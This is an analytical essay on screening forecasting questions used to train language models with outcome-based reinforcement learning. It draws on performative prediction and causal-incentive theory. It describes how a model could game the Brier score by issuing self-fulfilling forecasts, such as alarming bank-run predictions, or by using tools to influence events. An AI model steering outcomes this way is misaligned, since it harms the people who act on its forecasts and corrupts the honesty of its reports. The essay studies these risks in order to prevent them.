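# Screening Forecasting Questions for Outcomes the Forecast Could Influence

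## Forecasting models trained on real outcomes, and how a forecast can change its own answer

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can estimate the probability of a future event, such as rain tomorrow or a central bank cutting its rate. Since 2025 several groups have made models better at this through reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model tries out answers and a numerical reward makes high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the developers check whether the event happened and give a higher reward the closer the forecast was to the outcome.

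The method assumes that the model's answer doesn't affect the event. This is usually true, but some people act on the forecasts they read. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, give the example of an AI forecast of recession that discourages investors and so hurts the economy. A forecast that comes true because people believed it earns the same reward as one that would have been right anyway. A forecasting question is *influenceable* if the forecast given in answer to it could change its outcome, and an *influence screen* is any rule, classifier or human review that flags influenceable questions. One proposed safeguard is to identify these questions and remove them before training.

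### What a forecasting question contains

Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade contracts on future events, lists a daily question about rain in New York. The trading site Solflare carries the same market, and its *Will it rain in NYC on Jun 8, 2026?* resolves to Yes if more than zero inches of precipitation is recorded at Central Park that day.

Even a question this simple needs more rules than that. Kalshi's page for 15 June 2026 says that a trace of rain, too little to measure, counts. The market closes at 10:00 AM Eastern time after the release of the day's data, or a week after the day itself if no data have appeared by then. If the official report is still inconclusive, Kalshi uses the hourly readings from the same station. These rules are the *resolution criteria*. Kalshi's filing with the US regulator, *How much will it rain in New York City?* (2021), names the National Weather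 Service's Daily Climate Report for Central Park as the *resolution source*, the record that settles the answer. Revisions after the contract expires do not count.

The question is strictly about a figure in a report. The figure nearly always matches the weather, but anything that changes the figure changes the answer, whether or not it rained.

### From a probability to a reward

Most of these systems grade a forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the negative of this score as the reward, so the model receives −0.09 or −0.49. *AlphaBet*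 (2026), which describes a forecasting agent from October 2026, uses the same reward.

Why not shade the 0.7 up to 0.9, and collect a better score whenever the event happens? Because the misses cost too much. Suppose the true chance is 70%:

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

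The average Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)², where *p* is the true chance of the event and *f* is the forecast. The second term is zero only when the forecast equals the true chance, so statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that a forecaster who wants the best score should state its real belief. The first term measures how uncertain the event is. Ordinarily the forecaster can't change it, but a forecaster whose answer influences the event can lower it by moving *p* closer to 0 or 1.

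Training compares the rewards of several *rollouts* for each question. A rollout is one complete attempt, including any searches. Turtel and colleagues drew four per question in some of their runs, on 10,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket. In one version of the method, the program subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's own and adjusts the model to make the above-average answers more likely. If the event happened and the four forecasts were 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the 0.9 gets the biggest push, even if 0.7 was the sounder judgement. The model is pushed toward the true frequencies only over many questions, including some where the event doesn't happen and a forecast of 0.9 incurs a loss of 0.81. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that a forecast of 0.7 is calibrated only in aggregate, meaning that about 30% of such events should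 fail to happen. Heavy penalties for confident mistakes matter for calibration. When Turtel and colleagues rescaled the rewards within each question, which flattens those penalties, 39.3% of the model's forecasts landed in the bottom or top tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without the rescaling.

### Backtests and live training

A *backtest* uses questions that have already resolved and hides later information from the model. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a published training recipe, includes a question about the July 2025 match between Paris Saint-Germain and Real Madrid. The prompt contains background articles available on 8 July, the day before the match, and asks for the probability that Real Madrid wins. Real Madrid did not win. A developer who runs the recipe in late 2026 can sample 32 forecasts on that question, from 0.01 to 0.99. All of them are scored against the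 same result, and none can change it because the match has already been played.

Backtests are popular because the reward is available at once and developers can replay the same events as often as they like, which is the idea behind *Forecast-Dojo* (2026). The difficulty is keeping information from after the forecast date out of the prompt. Turtel and colleagues picked a random date in each question's life and gave the model only headlines from before it. Mantic, a forecasting company, used about 10,000 questions from after the model's training data ended, so that, in the words of Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, the resolution is "known to us but not to the model".

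*Live training* uses questions about events that are still open and adds the reward afterwards. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs on a daily cycle. At 20:00 it collects questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F. The model searches the web and gives a probability, and the system stores the whole rollout. At 20:30 the following evening, the system fetches the answers, fills in the rewards and updates the model. Over five days, an average of 35.65% of the questions had no retrievable answer by then, and the system discarded them. Because the events have not happened when the model makes its forecasts, the answers cannot leak to it, but the outcomes also stay open for about a day after the forecasts exist.

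When a model is trained on backtests, its forecasts can't influence its reward, because the outcomes are already settled. The remaining worry is how it behaves after release, when people read its forecasts of events that are still open. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a model trained on historical data has never had its own predictions affect that data. In their view, training therefore gave it no reason either to allow for its influence or to ignore it, so its behaviour after release depends on how it generalises. They imagine a model that learned from past stock prices and now predicts a price that its owners trade on. If it predicts a fall, the owners sell, and their selling causes the fall.

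*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) is more optimistic. It argues that if the training labels came about independently of the system's answers, the deployed system will keep acting as if its answers had no effect, whether or not they do. This seems right about the incentives in training, but it seems to assume too much about what the model learns from them. "Report the true probability" and "report whatever number will score best" earn the same reward on every backtest question. The two policies differ only where the forecast can influence the event, and a backtest contains no such case.

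Backtests have a partial defense, which is also a partial reply to Hubinger and colleagues. The Thinking Machines prompt presents the past as the present. Suppose a model treats the football match or a bank failure as still open, and shades its forecast towards a number it expects to come true once people read it. The outcome was already fixed, so the shaded forecast scores worse on average, and training would discourage this kind of steering. But this works only while the model cannot tell a backtest from real use, which is risky to rely on as models improve.

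### What has to be true for a forecast to earn reward by changing its event

Three conditions have to hold together:

1. The forecast exists before the question resolves.
2. The forecast reaches someone or something able to affect the event.
3. The reward depends on how the event turns out.

Backtests fail the timing condition. The training loop that Han and colleagues describe meets it, but live training alone does not create influence, because a forecast that sits in storage until the next evening reaches nobody. Influence becomes possible when the same forecasts also go to customers, a public page or a trading program (the "something" in the list need not be a person). The reward condition fails if the score doesn't depend on the outcome, for instance when a grader marks only the model's reasoning.

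A forecast of rain in Central Park meets two of the three conditions, because it is made before the outcome and the reward depends on the outcome. It fails the third because, although millions of people may read the forecast, none of them can make it rain. Suppose the true chance of rain is 20% and the model publishes 0.95. People carry umbrellas, but the chance stays at 20%, and the model's average Brier score is 0.72, which is very poor.

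Suppose the question is whether depositors will start a run on a particular bank this week. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it cannot repay everyone at once, and depositors who expect others to withdraw have good reason to withdraw first. Suppose the chance of a run is again 20%. An honest forecast of 0.2 that doesn't change that chance scores 0.16 on average. If a widely trusted model instead publishes 0.95, and the alarm raises the chance of a run to 95%, the average score is 0.0475. The model gets a better score for the forecast that makes a run likely, and the score does not count the damage.

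Those numbers are invented, and only evidence could show whether real depositors would respond so strongly to a model's forecast. But the direction of the incentive doesn't depend on the exact figures. The model doesn't need to plan anything, because training makes alarming forecasts more common if they keep scoring well on such questions.

Economists saw the difficulty long before language models. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces it to Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, who held that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would change the activity it was about. The name *performative prediction* covers every prediction that changes the distribution of the thing it predicts, including those that defeat themselves: a warning of heavy traffic sends drivers elsewhere and the road clears. The traffic question is influenceable too, although there the influence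 costs the forecaster accuracy. (The theory of when an honest forecast still exists under such feedback is a subject of its own.)

Most questions fall between those a forecast cannot affect, like the weather, and those it easily can, like a bank failure. Turtel and colleagues quote one from their data: "Will Trump say 'Ukraine' 20+ times during Macron presser today?" Trump alone controls the answer. A forecast could influence him only if he heard about it and cared, and no one can tell from the question's wording whether that would happen.

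### Tools and tampering

A model can affect an event even if nobody reads its forecast. In the system that Han and colleagues built, the model must run at least one web search before it answers, and the training treats its search queries as actions to reinforce. Searching for the weather doesn't change it, but a model that could also post messages, send email or place trades could influence an event directly while its probability stayed secret. An influence screen looks for questions that the *forecast* could change, so it may correctly pass a question whose outcome a model with enough tools could still interfere with. Limits on the model's tools have to address that risk.

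Other people can also interfere with outcomes. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026), in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, report that the temperature sensor at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport jumped to 22°C on the evening of 6 April 2026, after an afternoon that averaged 18°C. A Polymarket user won $14,000 on that reading. The temperature jumped again on 15 April, and another bet paid $20,000. The French weather service filed a police complaint alleging tampering. Nobody had confirmed the cause, although members of a weather forum suspected a battery-powered hairdryer. *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, in The Straits Times, reports that the second jump took 12 minutes and that Polymarket moved its Paris contracts to a different airport on 19 April.

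If somebody did heat the sensor, the motive was a bet, and no model's forecast was involved. In training, the label would be wrong, and the model would lose reward for correctly forecasting the weather. A screen for influence need not catch this, because the defect is in the resolution source. The distinction is imperfect, since a published forecast can move betting odds and so change what a tamperer stands to gain, but that route seems too indirect to justify calling every temperature question influenceable.

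A screen therefore has a fairly narrow job, and its value depends on how accurate it is and how it changes the *training mix*, the shares of topics, time spans and question types that remain. A *miss* lets an influenceable question into training, and a *false alarm* removes a harmless one. The Trump example suggests that both errors will be common if the screen uses only the question's text. Thinking Machines' post with Mantic lists geopolitics, politics, technology, business and economic policy as fields that need judgement-based forecasting because they often lack the data for ordinary statistics. Many people in these fields also read forecasts and can act on them, so a strict enough screen could leave a model trained mostly on questions about subjects such as rain and football.

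## Theory: when an outcome depends on the forecast

An influence screen usually has little more than a question's text to go on, but whether the question is influenceable depends on whether a published forecast could causally affect the event. Theorists have defined this idea precisely and worked out what a forecaster rewarded by the Brier score could gain from influencing the outcome. The gain depends heavily on how strong the influence is, so a screen would be more useful if it estimated that strength instead of only answering yes or no.

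### Incentive and ability

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) represents a decision problem as a graph. One node is the system's decision, another is its reward, and the rest are other relevant variables. An arrow from A to B means that a change in A can change B.

When a system answers questions about the future, its answer is the decision. Arrows run from the question, the answer and the state of the world to the reward, because a grader needs all three to check the answer. If people read the answer and can act on it, as depositors can with a forecast of a bank run, another arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world.

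The arrow from the world to the reward gives the system an incentive to influence the world. The arrow from the answer to the world gives it the ability. A developer can remove the problem by cutting either arrow. A screen tries to keep only the questions for which the arrow from the answer to the world is missing. (Some training schemes cut one arrow or the other by never rewarding a forecast that people have read, which needs no screen.)

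In the 2019 paper, a system has an incentive to influence something if it would score better with that thing under its control. By this test, a rain forecaster has an incentive to control the weather, since it could get a perfect score by making the weather match its forecasts. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) objects that this definition overstates the incentives that shape behaviour, because it counts events that the system cannot bring about. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines an *instrumental control incentive*. A system can have this incentive over a variable only if the graph has a chain of arrows from the decision, through that variable, to the reward. A forecast can help cause a bank run but not rain in Central Park, so only the bank run meets this condition.

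This is close to what a screen should look for, and it usefully leaves out side effects. A recession forecast might hurt some hotels by reducing their bookings, but training doesn't reward the forecast for that if bookings don't affect the outcome in question.

The test shows whether an incentive is possible, but Everitt and Carey's group warn that it can't compare the strength of different incentives. This is a serious drawback because almost every question about human affairs has some weak causal path from a published forecast to the outcome. Even in the question about how often Trump would say "Ukraine", an aide might have shown him the forecast. A screen that applied the test literally would reject nearly everything except questions about short-range weather. The test also requires a correct causal graph, and causal diagrams cope badly with relationships that change over time. For example,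 a question about a small bank may be harmless until a newspaper starts to print the model's forecasts.

### Events with no correct forecast

Ordinarily, a forecast is correct if it equals the probability of the event. If the forecast can influence the event, that probability depends on the forecast. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, therefore call a forecast correct only if it equals the probability of the event after that forecast is issued. Such a forecast is a *fixed point*.

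Some events don't have one. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of a large Covid outbreak is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always comes. If the forecast is 80%, there is no outbreak. If it is 30%, there is one. Every number from 0 to 1 is wrong. (There is still a best-scoring number. A forecast of exactly 50% leaves the government idle and the outbreak certain, for a Brier score of 0.25, and every other forecast does worse.)

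An outcome is *forecast-invariant* if its probability is the same whatever forecast anybody issues. Rain in Central Park is forecast-invariant. The Covid outbreak is not, but it becomes so if the forecaster instead gives one probability of an outbreak if the government imposes distancing and another if it doesn't. Those probabilities are 0 and 1, whatever the forecast.

Boeken and colleagues connect forecast-invariance to a property of causal graphs called *d-separation*. Two items in a graph are d-separated, given some known facts, if every path between them is blocked. A path here may run along arrows or against them. What blocks it depends on how the arrows meet:

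- **Chain.** In forecast → distancing → infections, knowing the middle item blocks the path. Once you know whether the government imposed distancing, the forecast tells you nothing more about infections.
- **Common cause.** If one thing causes two others, knowing the cause blocks the path between its effects.
- **Common effect.** This path is blocked until you learn about the effect, and then it opens.

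The last rule is counterintuitive because it means that adding a condition to a question can make the problem worse. Suppose a central bank gives emergency loans both to banks with hidden losses and to banks that an alarming forecast has put under pressure. On its own, the forecast is no evidence about hidden losses. But if you learn that a bank received a loan, an alarming forecast helps explain the loan and so makes hidden losses less likely. Since hidden losses can also cause a run, the forecast is now informative about the run in a way it wasn't before.

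Boeken and colleagues prove that if the conditions d-separate the forecast from the outcome in the graph, the outcome is forecast-invariant under those conditions and a correct forecast exists. If the conditions leave any path between the two open, the graph alone cannot guarantee a correct forecast, because some mechanism that fits the graph has none, as in the Covid example.

For an unconditional question, the test is whether any causal path leads from the forecast to the outcome. For a conditional question, the condition has to block every such path. In "Will this bank suffer a run if the central bank guarantees its deposits?", the condition blocks the path through the central bank's reaction, but depositors can still read the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money.

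Boeken and colleagues concede that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice. They cite a study of Covid forecasting in Germany and Poland that approximated it by keeping its forecasts short-range, so that new public health measures would have little effect on them.

### Conditional questions can still reward a false forecast

A forecast-invariant question always has a correct answer, but the Brier score may reward a different one. Suppose a manager will follow whichever of two plans has the higher forecast chance of success. Plan A would succeed 50% of the time and plan B 25%. The numbers come from Boeken and colleagues, who adapted them from earlier work, and the manager is added for illustration. Both chances are forecast-invariant because the forecast doesn't affect how well either plan works.

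An honest forecaster reports 50% for plan A and 25% for plan B. The manager follows plan A, and the average Brier score is 0.25, the same as for a coin toss. A dishonest forecaster reports 20% for plan A and 25% for plan B. The manager follows plan B, and the average score is about 0.19, because plan B's outcome is easier to predict. The false figure for plan A doesn't hurt the forecaster's score, since nobody tries plan A. The dishonest forecaster therefore gets a better score by steering the manager to the worse plan.

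In that example the forecast is at least right about the plan that the manager follows. Boeken and colleagues prove that, under the Brier score and practically any other scoring rule of the usual kind, a forecast can score better by being wrong even about that plan. Their proof uses a contrived reaction, in which the manager follows plan B only on reading a forecast of exactly 30% for it, and otherwise follows plan A. An honest forecast of 25% for plan B leads to plan A and a score of 0.25. A false forecast of 30% leads to plan B and a better score of 0.19, although it is wrong about the plan followed. No real manager behaves like this, but the proof only has to show that no such rule is safe against every possible reaction.

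A conditional question therefore needs two checks. The condition must block every path from the forecast to the outcome, and the forecast must not affect which condition occurs. An unconditional question that is forecast-invariant, such as whether it will rain, does not need the second check, and the Brier score works on it as designed.

### Why the best-scoring forecast is usually not a fixed point

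Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, treat a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point. If the event's probability responds to the forecast without a jump like the one at 50% in the Covid example, at least one fixed point exists. If the probability always moves by less than the forecast does, there is exactly one.

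Proper scoring rules do not, in general, give that single honest forecast the best score. For any strictly proper rule, Oesterheld and colleagues construct cases where the forecast has only weak influence and there is a unique fixed point, but another forecast scores better. They also show, under fairly mild assumptions about how the influence varies, that the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it is at one end of the scale.

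This happens because the Brier score splits into an accuracy part and an uncertainty part. At a fixed point the forecast matches the event's probability, so a tiny change in the forecast barely reduces accuracy. But the change also moves the probability, and the score improves if the event becomes more predictable. Unless these effects happen to cancel, some small departure from the honest forecast improves the score.

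Their model of a bank run has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. If a newspaper's AI forecasts one of these, the chance of a run equals the forecast. The expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so the score is the same for a calm bank and one that will probably fail. A forecast of 100% gets a better score than any of these, 0.054, because it raises the chance of a run to 94.6%.

### How much a forecaster gains from weak and strong influence

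The simplest version of the problem has influence that follows a straight line. Let *p* be the forecast and *q* the event's true chance after the forecast comes out, with

*q* = *a* + *bp*.

Here *a* is the chance of the event if the forecast is 0, and *b* is how much that chance rises if the forecast is 1 instead. The average Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². Substituting for *q* gives

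*a* + (*b* − 2*a*)*p* + (1 − 2*b*)*p*².

The fixed point is *a*/(1 − *b*). Consider one case of weak influence and one of strong influence:

| Case | Forecast | True chance afterwards | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.2 | 0.375 (fixed point) | 0.375 | 0.2344 |
| | 0.333 (best score) | 0.367 | 0.2333 |
| *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.6 | 0.5 (fixed point) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| | 0 (best score, tied) | 0.2 | 0.20 |
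| | 1 (best score, tied) | 0.8 | 0.20 |

When the forecast's influence is weak, a dishonest forecaster lowers the number by about four percentage points and gains about 0.001. The resulting forecast is wrong by about three points, a flaw that users would hardly notice.

When the influence is strong, the best-scoring forecasts are 0 and 1, and the honest forecast of 0.5 scores worst. Above *b* = 0.5 the coefficient of *p*² is negative, so the best score is always at one end of the scale. The event happens 80% of the time if the forecaster picks 1 and 20% of the time if they pick 0. Both forecasts have the same expected score, so a forecaster who only wants to score well has no reason to prefer either, even if the event is a war.

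When *b* is below 0.5 and the best forecast is not 0 or 1, the gain from dishonesty is *b*²(½ − *p*\*)²/(1 − 2*b*), where *p*\* is the fixed point. Halving *b* from 0.2 to 0.1, with the fixed point still at 0.375, cuts the gain to about a fifth. The formula also covers self-defeating forecasts, for which *b* is negative. With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = −0.4, roughly the traffic warning example, the gain is less than 0.001. When *b* is negative, the dishonest forecast is shaded towards 50%, and moving to an extreme forecast never improves the expected score.

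Oesterheld and colleagues simulated the same straight-line influence and found that their limits on the forecaster's error are tight up to a strength of 0.5. For a yes-or-no question, the limit is half the strength *b*, so a strength of 0.1 can shift the best-scoring forecast by at most five percentage points from the truth. They also simulated questions with five possible outcomes. Errors of more than 5 to 10% were common in these toy models, even though nobody had tuned them to produce large errors.

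So a screen should estimate *b*, at least roughly. A yes-or-no screen treats *b* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.6 alike, although 0.02 is harmless in practice and 0.6 makes the honest forecast the worst choice. It must either discard most questions about people or let the dangerous ones through. A developer with an estimate can set a threshold, and can move it if the remaining questions cover too narrow a range.

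We can't estimate *b* from a question's wording alone, because it also depends on who reads the forecast. For a question about a bank, *b* is near zero if the forecast comes from a laboratory that publishes nothing, but perhaps large if it comes from a service that millions of depositors consult. So a developer who releases a more popular product in effect changes *b* for every question in the set.

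### Four rollouts behind one published forecast

If a developer draws four rollouts per question and publishes their average, the event's chance depends on that average. Moving one rollout's forecast from 0 to 1 then changes the chance by only *b*/4, with the other three rollouts treated as part of the environment.

Under strong influence, each rollout's pull is 0.15 instead of 0.6. Suppose three rollouts say 0.5 and the fourth jumps to 1. The published average is 0.625, the event's chance rises to 0.575, and the fourth rollout scores 0.425 on average. That is much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored at 0.5, whereas the same jump greatly improved a single forecaster's score. Under weak influence, with the other three at the fixed point, the most that one rollout can gain by shading its forecast falls from about 0.001 to about 0.00004.

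Some training methods subtract the group's average reward, which should weaken the pull further. If a shift in the event's probability improves every rollout's score by the same amount, the subtraction removes the improvement. Oesterheld and colleagues have a similar result for prediction markets, where prices settle close to a fixed point if each trader has little influence.

Averaging helps only if each rollout is scored on its own forecast. If all four receive the score of the published average, they all gain when they shift their forecasts together, and the full *b* applies again. Averaging also doesn't help if the developer publishes one rollout and rewards that one. A screen that estimates *b* therefore has to account for how the developer publishes and scores forecasts, which is much easier to find out than how depositors will behave.

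### Calibration doesn't reveal influence

A result in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) suggests that developers can't skip the screen and just check afterwards that the forecasts match the outcomes, although the result is encouraging in other ways.

Economists proved in 1954 that forecasts can influence events and still be calibrated, but they didn't show how to find such forecasts. Perdomo does, with algorithms that repeatedly issue a forecast, see the outcome, and adjust. These algorithms stay calibrated even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, so they can handle any way in which forecasts might influence events, including sudden jumps. The final forecaster picks at random among the forecasting rules from all the rounds, and its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

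This is consistent with the Covid example, where no single forecast is correct, because the forecast is chosen at random. A forecaster that publishes 49% half the time and 51% the other half sees an outbreak half the time, so its forecasts look right on average. An outbreak follows every 49% forecast and no 51% forecast, but Perdomo's guarantee for that algorithm covers only checks that vary smoothly with the forecast, which barely differ between 49% and 51%.

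Perdomo also proves that a forecaster can pass every calibration check of this sort and still have the worst average score available. The forecast of 0.5 in the case of strong influence is an example. The event then happens half the time, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated, but it explains none of the variation in outcomes. The record of forecasts and outcomes would not show that the forecast had any influence, and Perdomo remarks that an observer might conclude the forecaster was just a great predictor.

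This leaves two problems for training. Perdomo's algorithms find calibrated forecasts, but reinforcement learning on the Brier score isn't guaranteed to, because steering the outcome can earn a better score than being calibrated. When several forecasts are calibrated, as with the bank at 10%, 60% and 90%, calibration alone can't determine which one to publish.

Perdomo criticizes calibrated forecasts for giving up the accuracy they could gain by steering people. Perdomo regards influence as "a feature, not a bug", since the purpose of predicting disease is to prevent it. That seems right for a hospital that has chosen its goal, but it fits a general forecasting model badly, because the Brier score rewards predictable outcomes, whether or not they are good.

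### What the theory leaves open

These results describe the best-scoring forecast for a forecaster who already knows how the world will react. Oesterheld and colleagues explicitly assume this knowledge. A model in training has only its rewards to learn from, and according to *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, a system's behavior depends on details such as the training algorithm. The model might therefore never learn to act on the incentive to influence the outcome.

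A rough calculation suggests that this, too, depends on *b*. Suppose one model forecasts honestly, another gives the best-scoring forecast, and each answers a separate set of similar questions. With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.2, each model would need to answer about 37,000 questions before the random noise in the comparison shrank to the size of the gain in score. With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.6, each would need only 64. Real training compares rollouts on the same question, which changes both numbers, but they are so far apart that strong influence should still be far easier to detect in training. Even then, the model has to try extreme forecasts on such questions and generalize from one question to the next.

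The result also depends on which forecasts are rewarded. Suppose a developer publishes forecasts from the current model, waits for the events, and then trains the next version on fresh rollouts that nobody has read. The published forecasts have influenced the outcomes, but the training rollouts can't, so the best policy is to match what happened. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated updates of this kind lead to fixed points under suitable conditions. With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.6, a published forecast of 0.8 would be followed by 0.68, then 0.61, then 0.56, and so on towards 0.5. The same question would be dangerous if the published forecasts were rewarded.

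The 0.2, the 0.6 and the formula for the bank run are invented, so none of this gives a value of *b* for a real question. Real influence also may not follow a straight line. Depositors may ignore every forecast below some level and panic above it, and a single number would then be misleading. Values for *b* have to come from measurements of how people respond to forecasts. Experiments and field studies have made some of these measurements.

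## Published training pipelines: what their question filters check

Before training, some developers discard most of the forecasting questions they collect. Often using a language model to read the questions, they drop those that nobody could settle, that give away their own answers, or that are too trivial to be worth forecasting. They could also screen for outcomes the forecast could influence, but none of the published pipelines discussed below describes such a screen, and some of their filters favor questions it would flag.

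### Three filters for questions about tomorrow

FutureWorld, the live training system that Han and colleagues built, has the most use for a screen, because its questions are still open when the model answers them. The system collects material from 72 websites and turns it into yes-or-no questions with fixed rules and templates. A language model, ByteDance's Seed 1.6, then checks each question against three criteria:

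1. Public evidence will show whether the event happened.
2. The question concerns a meaningful real-world outcome.
3. The question is safe to release, with no sensitive or harmful content.

A question that fails any check is removed. The filtering model is given only the question and sometimes a short description, and it doesn't search the web, which saves money. These inputs are probably enough to judge whether a question can be settled, but they would limit an influence screen, because a description of the event won't show who reads the forecasts.

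On an average day about 2,047 questions pass the filters, and the system keeps 500 of them. To choose them, it sorts the questions into topics by keyword, divides the 500 places as evenly as it can among the topics, groups similar questions within each topic, and keeps one from each group. It then discards any whose answers it can't retrieve the next evening, which would leave about 320 for training.

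Some of the missing answers are only late, and others are missing because the event was postponed or canceled. Discarding these questions has a side effect that Han and colleagues don't discuss. If a published forecast alarmed an event's organizers into postponing it, the question would be discarded and the forecast would get no reward. The short deadline also gives some protection, since a forecast's influence can only increase its reward by changing the outcome within about a day. That is long enough for a forecast to cause a bank run, but not for a forecast of recession to change how much companies invest.

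None of the three criteria checks whether a forecast could influence the outcome. A question about whether a named bank will fail tomorrow has a public answer and clearly matters, so it would pass unless the safety filter rejected it as sensitive. Han and colleagues do not print the wording of their filter prompts, which could include an instruction about influence, though one would not obviously fit under any of the published criteria. The second criterion may raise the share of influenceable questions, since people are more likely to act on a forecast about something that matters to them.

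### From 744,963 candidate questions to 52,183

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) includes its prompts and describes OpenForesight, a set of backtest questions made from news reports. The researchers started with 248,321 articles published between June 2023 and April 2025, mostly by Forbes and the Hindustan Times, and had a language model write three questions from each. Every question asks for a short answer, usually a name or a place, that appears in the article. For example, one asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. A second language model did most of the filtering.

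| Stage | Questions left | What the stage removes |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 744,963 | Nothing |
| Validation | 295,274 | Questions that the article doesn't clearly settle, or that have more than one right answer |
| Selection | 157,260 | All but the best question from each article |
| Leakage | 150,500 | Questions that still contain their own answer after a rewrite |
| Answer type | 62,279 | Questions with numeric answers |
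| Date | 52,183 | Questions that resolved too early, before 2024 |

About 7% of the candidate questions pass the filters. To check the answers, Chandak and colleagues gave a larger model each remaining question with its source article. The model answered 95% correctly, so the data set's answers are right for nearly all of these questions.

The validation prompt has five criteria and the selection prompt has seven. They cover grammar, clarity, the form of the answer, whether the article settles it, and how many people the outcome matters to, but not whether a forecast could change the outcome. Chandak and colleagues also checked their test questions by hand, and kept 302 of an initial 1,000 after automatic and manual filtering. Their written guidelines give reviewers four reasons to reject a question: it has several possible answers, it resolves too late, it is too local, or its answer is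 already well known. None of these reasons concerns a forecast's influence on the outcome.

When several questions from an article are good enough, the selection prompt tells the model to pick the one with the highest impact, considering, among other things, whether the outcome would be "enabling meaningful action". The prompt for writing questions similarly favors those where an early forecast would have a significant effect on many people. These criteria are sensible if the aim is a useful forecaster, but they are likely to favor questions whose outcomes the forecast could influence.

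However, a question can have a large impact even if a forecast can't influence its outcome. An early hurricane forecast lets thousands of people leave the coast, but it doesn't change the hurricane's path. A forecast that a company will replace its chief executive can influence the outcome, because board members may act on it. An influence screen has to separate these two cases, which a measure of how many people care about the outcome can't do.

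### What happened without the leakage filter

Chandak and colleagues ran an ablation on their filters, an experiment that removes one part of a system to find out what it contributes. Over 40% of the questions that reached the leakage stage contained the answer in their text, for example in the background paragraph, even though the prompt for writing questions forbids this. The second model rewrote the offending passages, and an exact text search caught most of what it missed.

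They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, on three sets of questions:

- **30,000 questions with no filtering.** The model became worse at forecasting than it had been before training. Chandak and colleagues suggest that it may have learned shortcuts.
- **30,000 questions with only the leakage repaired.** The model improved.
- **10,000 questions with every filter applied.** The model reached higher accuracy and a better Brier score with a third of the data.

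Some of the gain in the last comparison could be due to the source, because the 10,000 questions all came from Forbes articles. The evidence that leakage does damage is much stronger. When a prompt contains the answer, the model earns a high reward for copying it, which doesn't help on questions that don't contain the answer.

This is the best evidence in these papers that a defect in the questions can change what a model learns. Judging only by the sizes involved, I don't think the finding extends very far to influence. Leaked answers were present in a large share of the questions and yield almost the full reward every time, whereas weak influence of the sort described earlier yields about 0.001 per question. Strong influence yields more, but it should be much rarer. The same experimental design would work for influence, though. A developer could train one model with an influence screen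 and another without it, on the same stream of questions, and compare them. This would require live questions and published forecasts, because on a backtest the two models would differ only in their mix of questions.

### Leakage filters and influence screens guard opposite directions

In the previous section's causal graphs, leakage is a path from the outcome to the forecast, and influence runs the opposite way. Most of the remaining filters in the published pipelines guard against leakage.

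The Thinking Machines recipe filters questions almost entirely by date. It draws on 869 events from a public collection of prediction-market questions. It trains on events that closed before 20 October 2025, validates on events that first appeared on or after that date, and drops the 49 that were open across the boundary. It also removes duplicates, keeping the earliest version of each question. In a backtest, the earliest version is the hardest to forecast because it comes with the least information. In live use, the earliest forecast would also give people the most time to react.

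Turtel and colleagues applied their strictest checks only to the 1,265 test questions. They used a language model to find news stories that contained information from after the forecast date, and they removed questions on which nobody had traded, to compare their forecasting model fairly with the market. For the 10,000 training questions from Polymarket, they describe only the limit on headline dates. They then added 100,000 automatically generated training questions. A human reviewer couldn't read that many, so any screen would have to be largely automatic.

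*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model does its own searching during training. All 2,113 training questions had already resolved, so the main danger is that a search returns a page written after the event. To guard against this, the system never opens prediction-market sites, it drops pages and deletes lines dated after the forecast, and another language model judges whether each remaining result reveals the answer.

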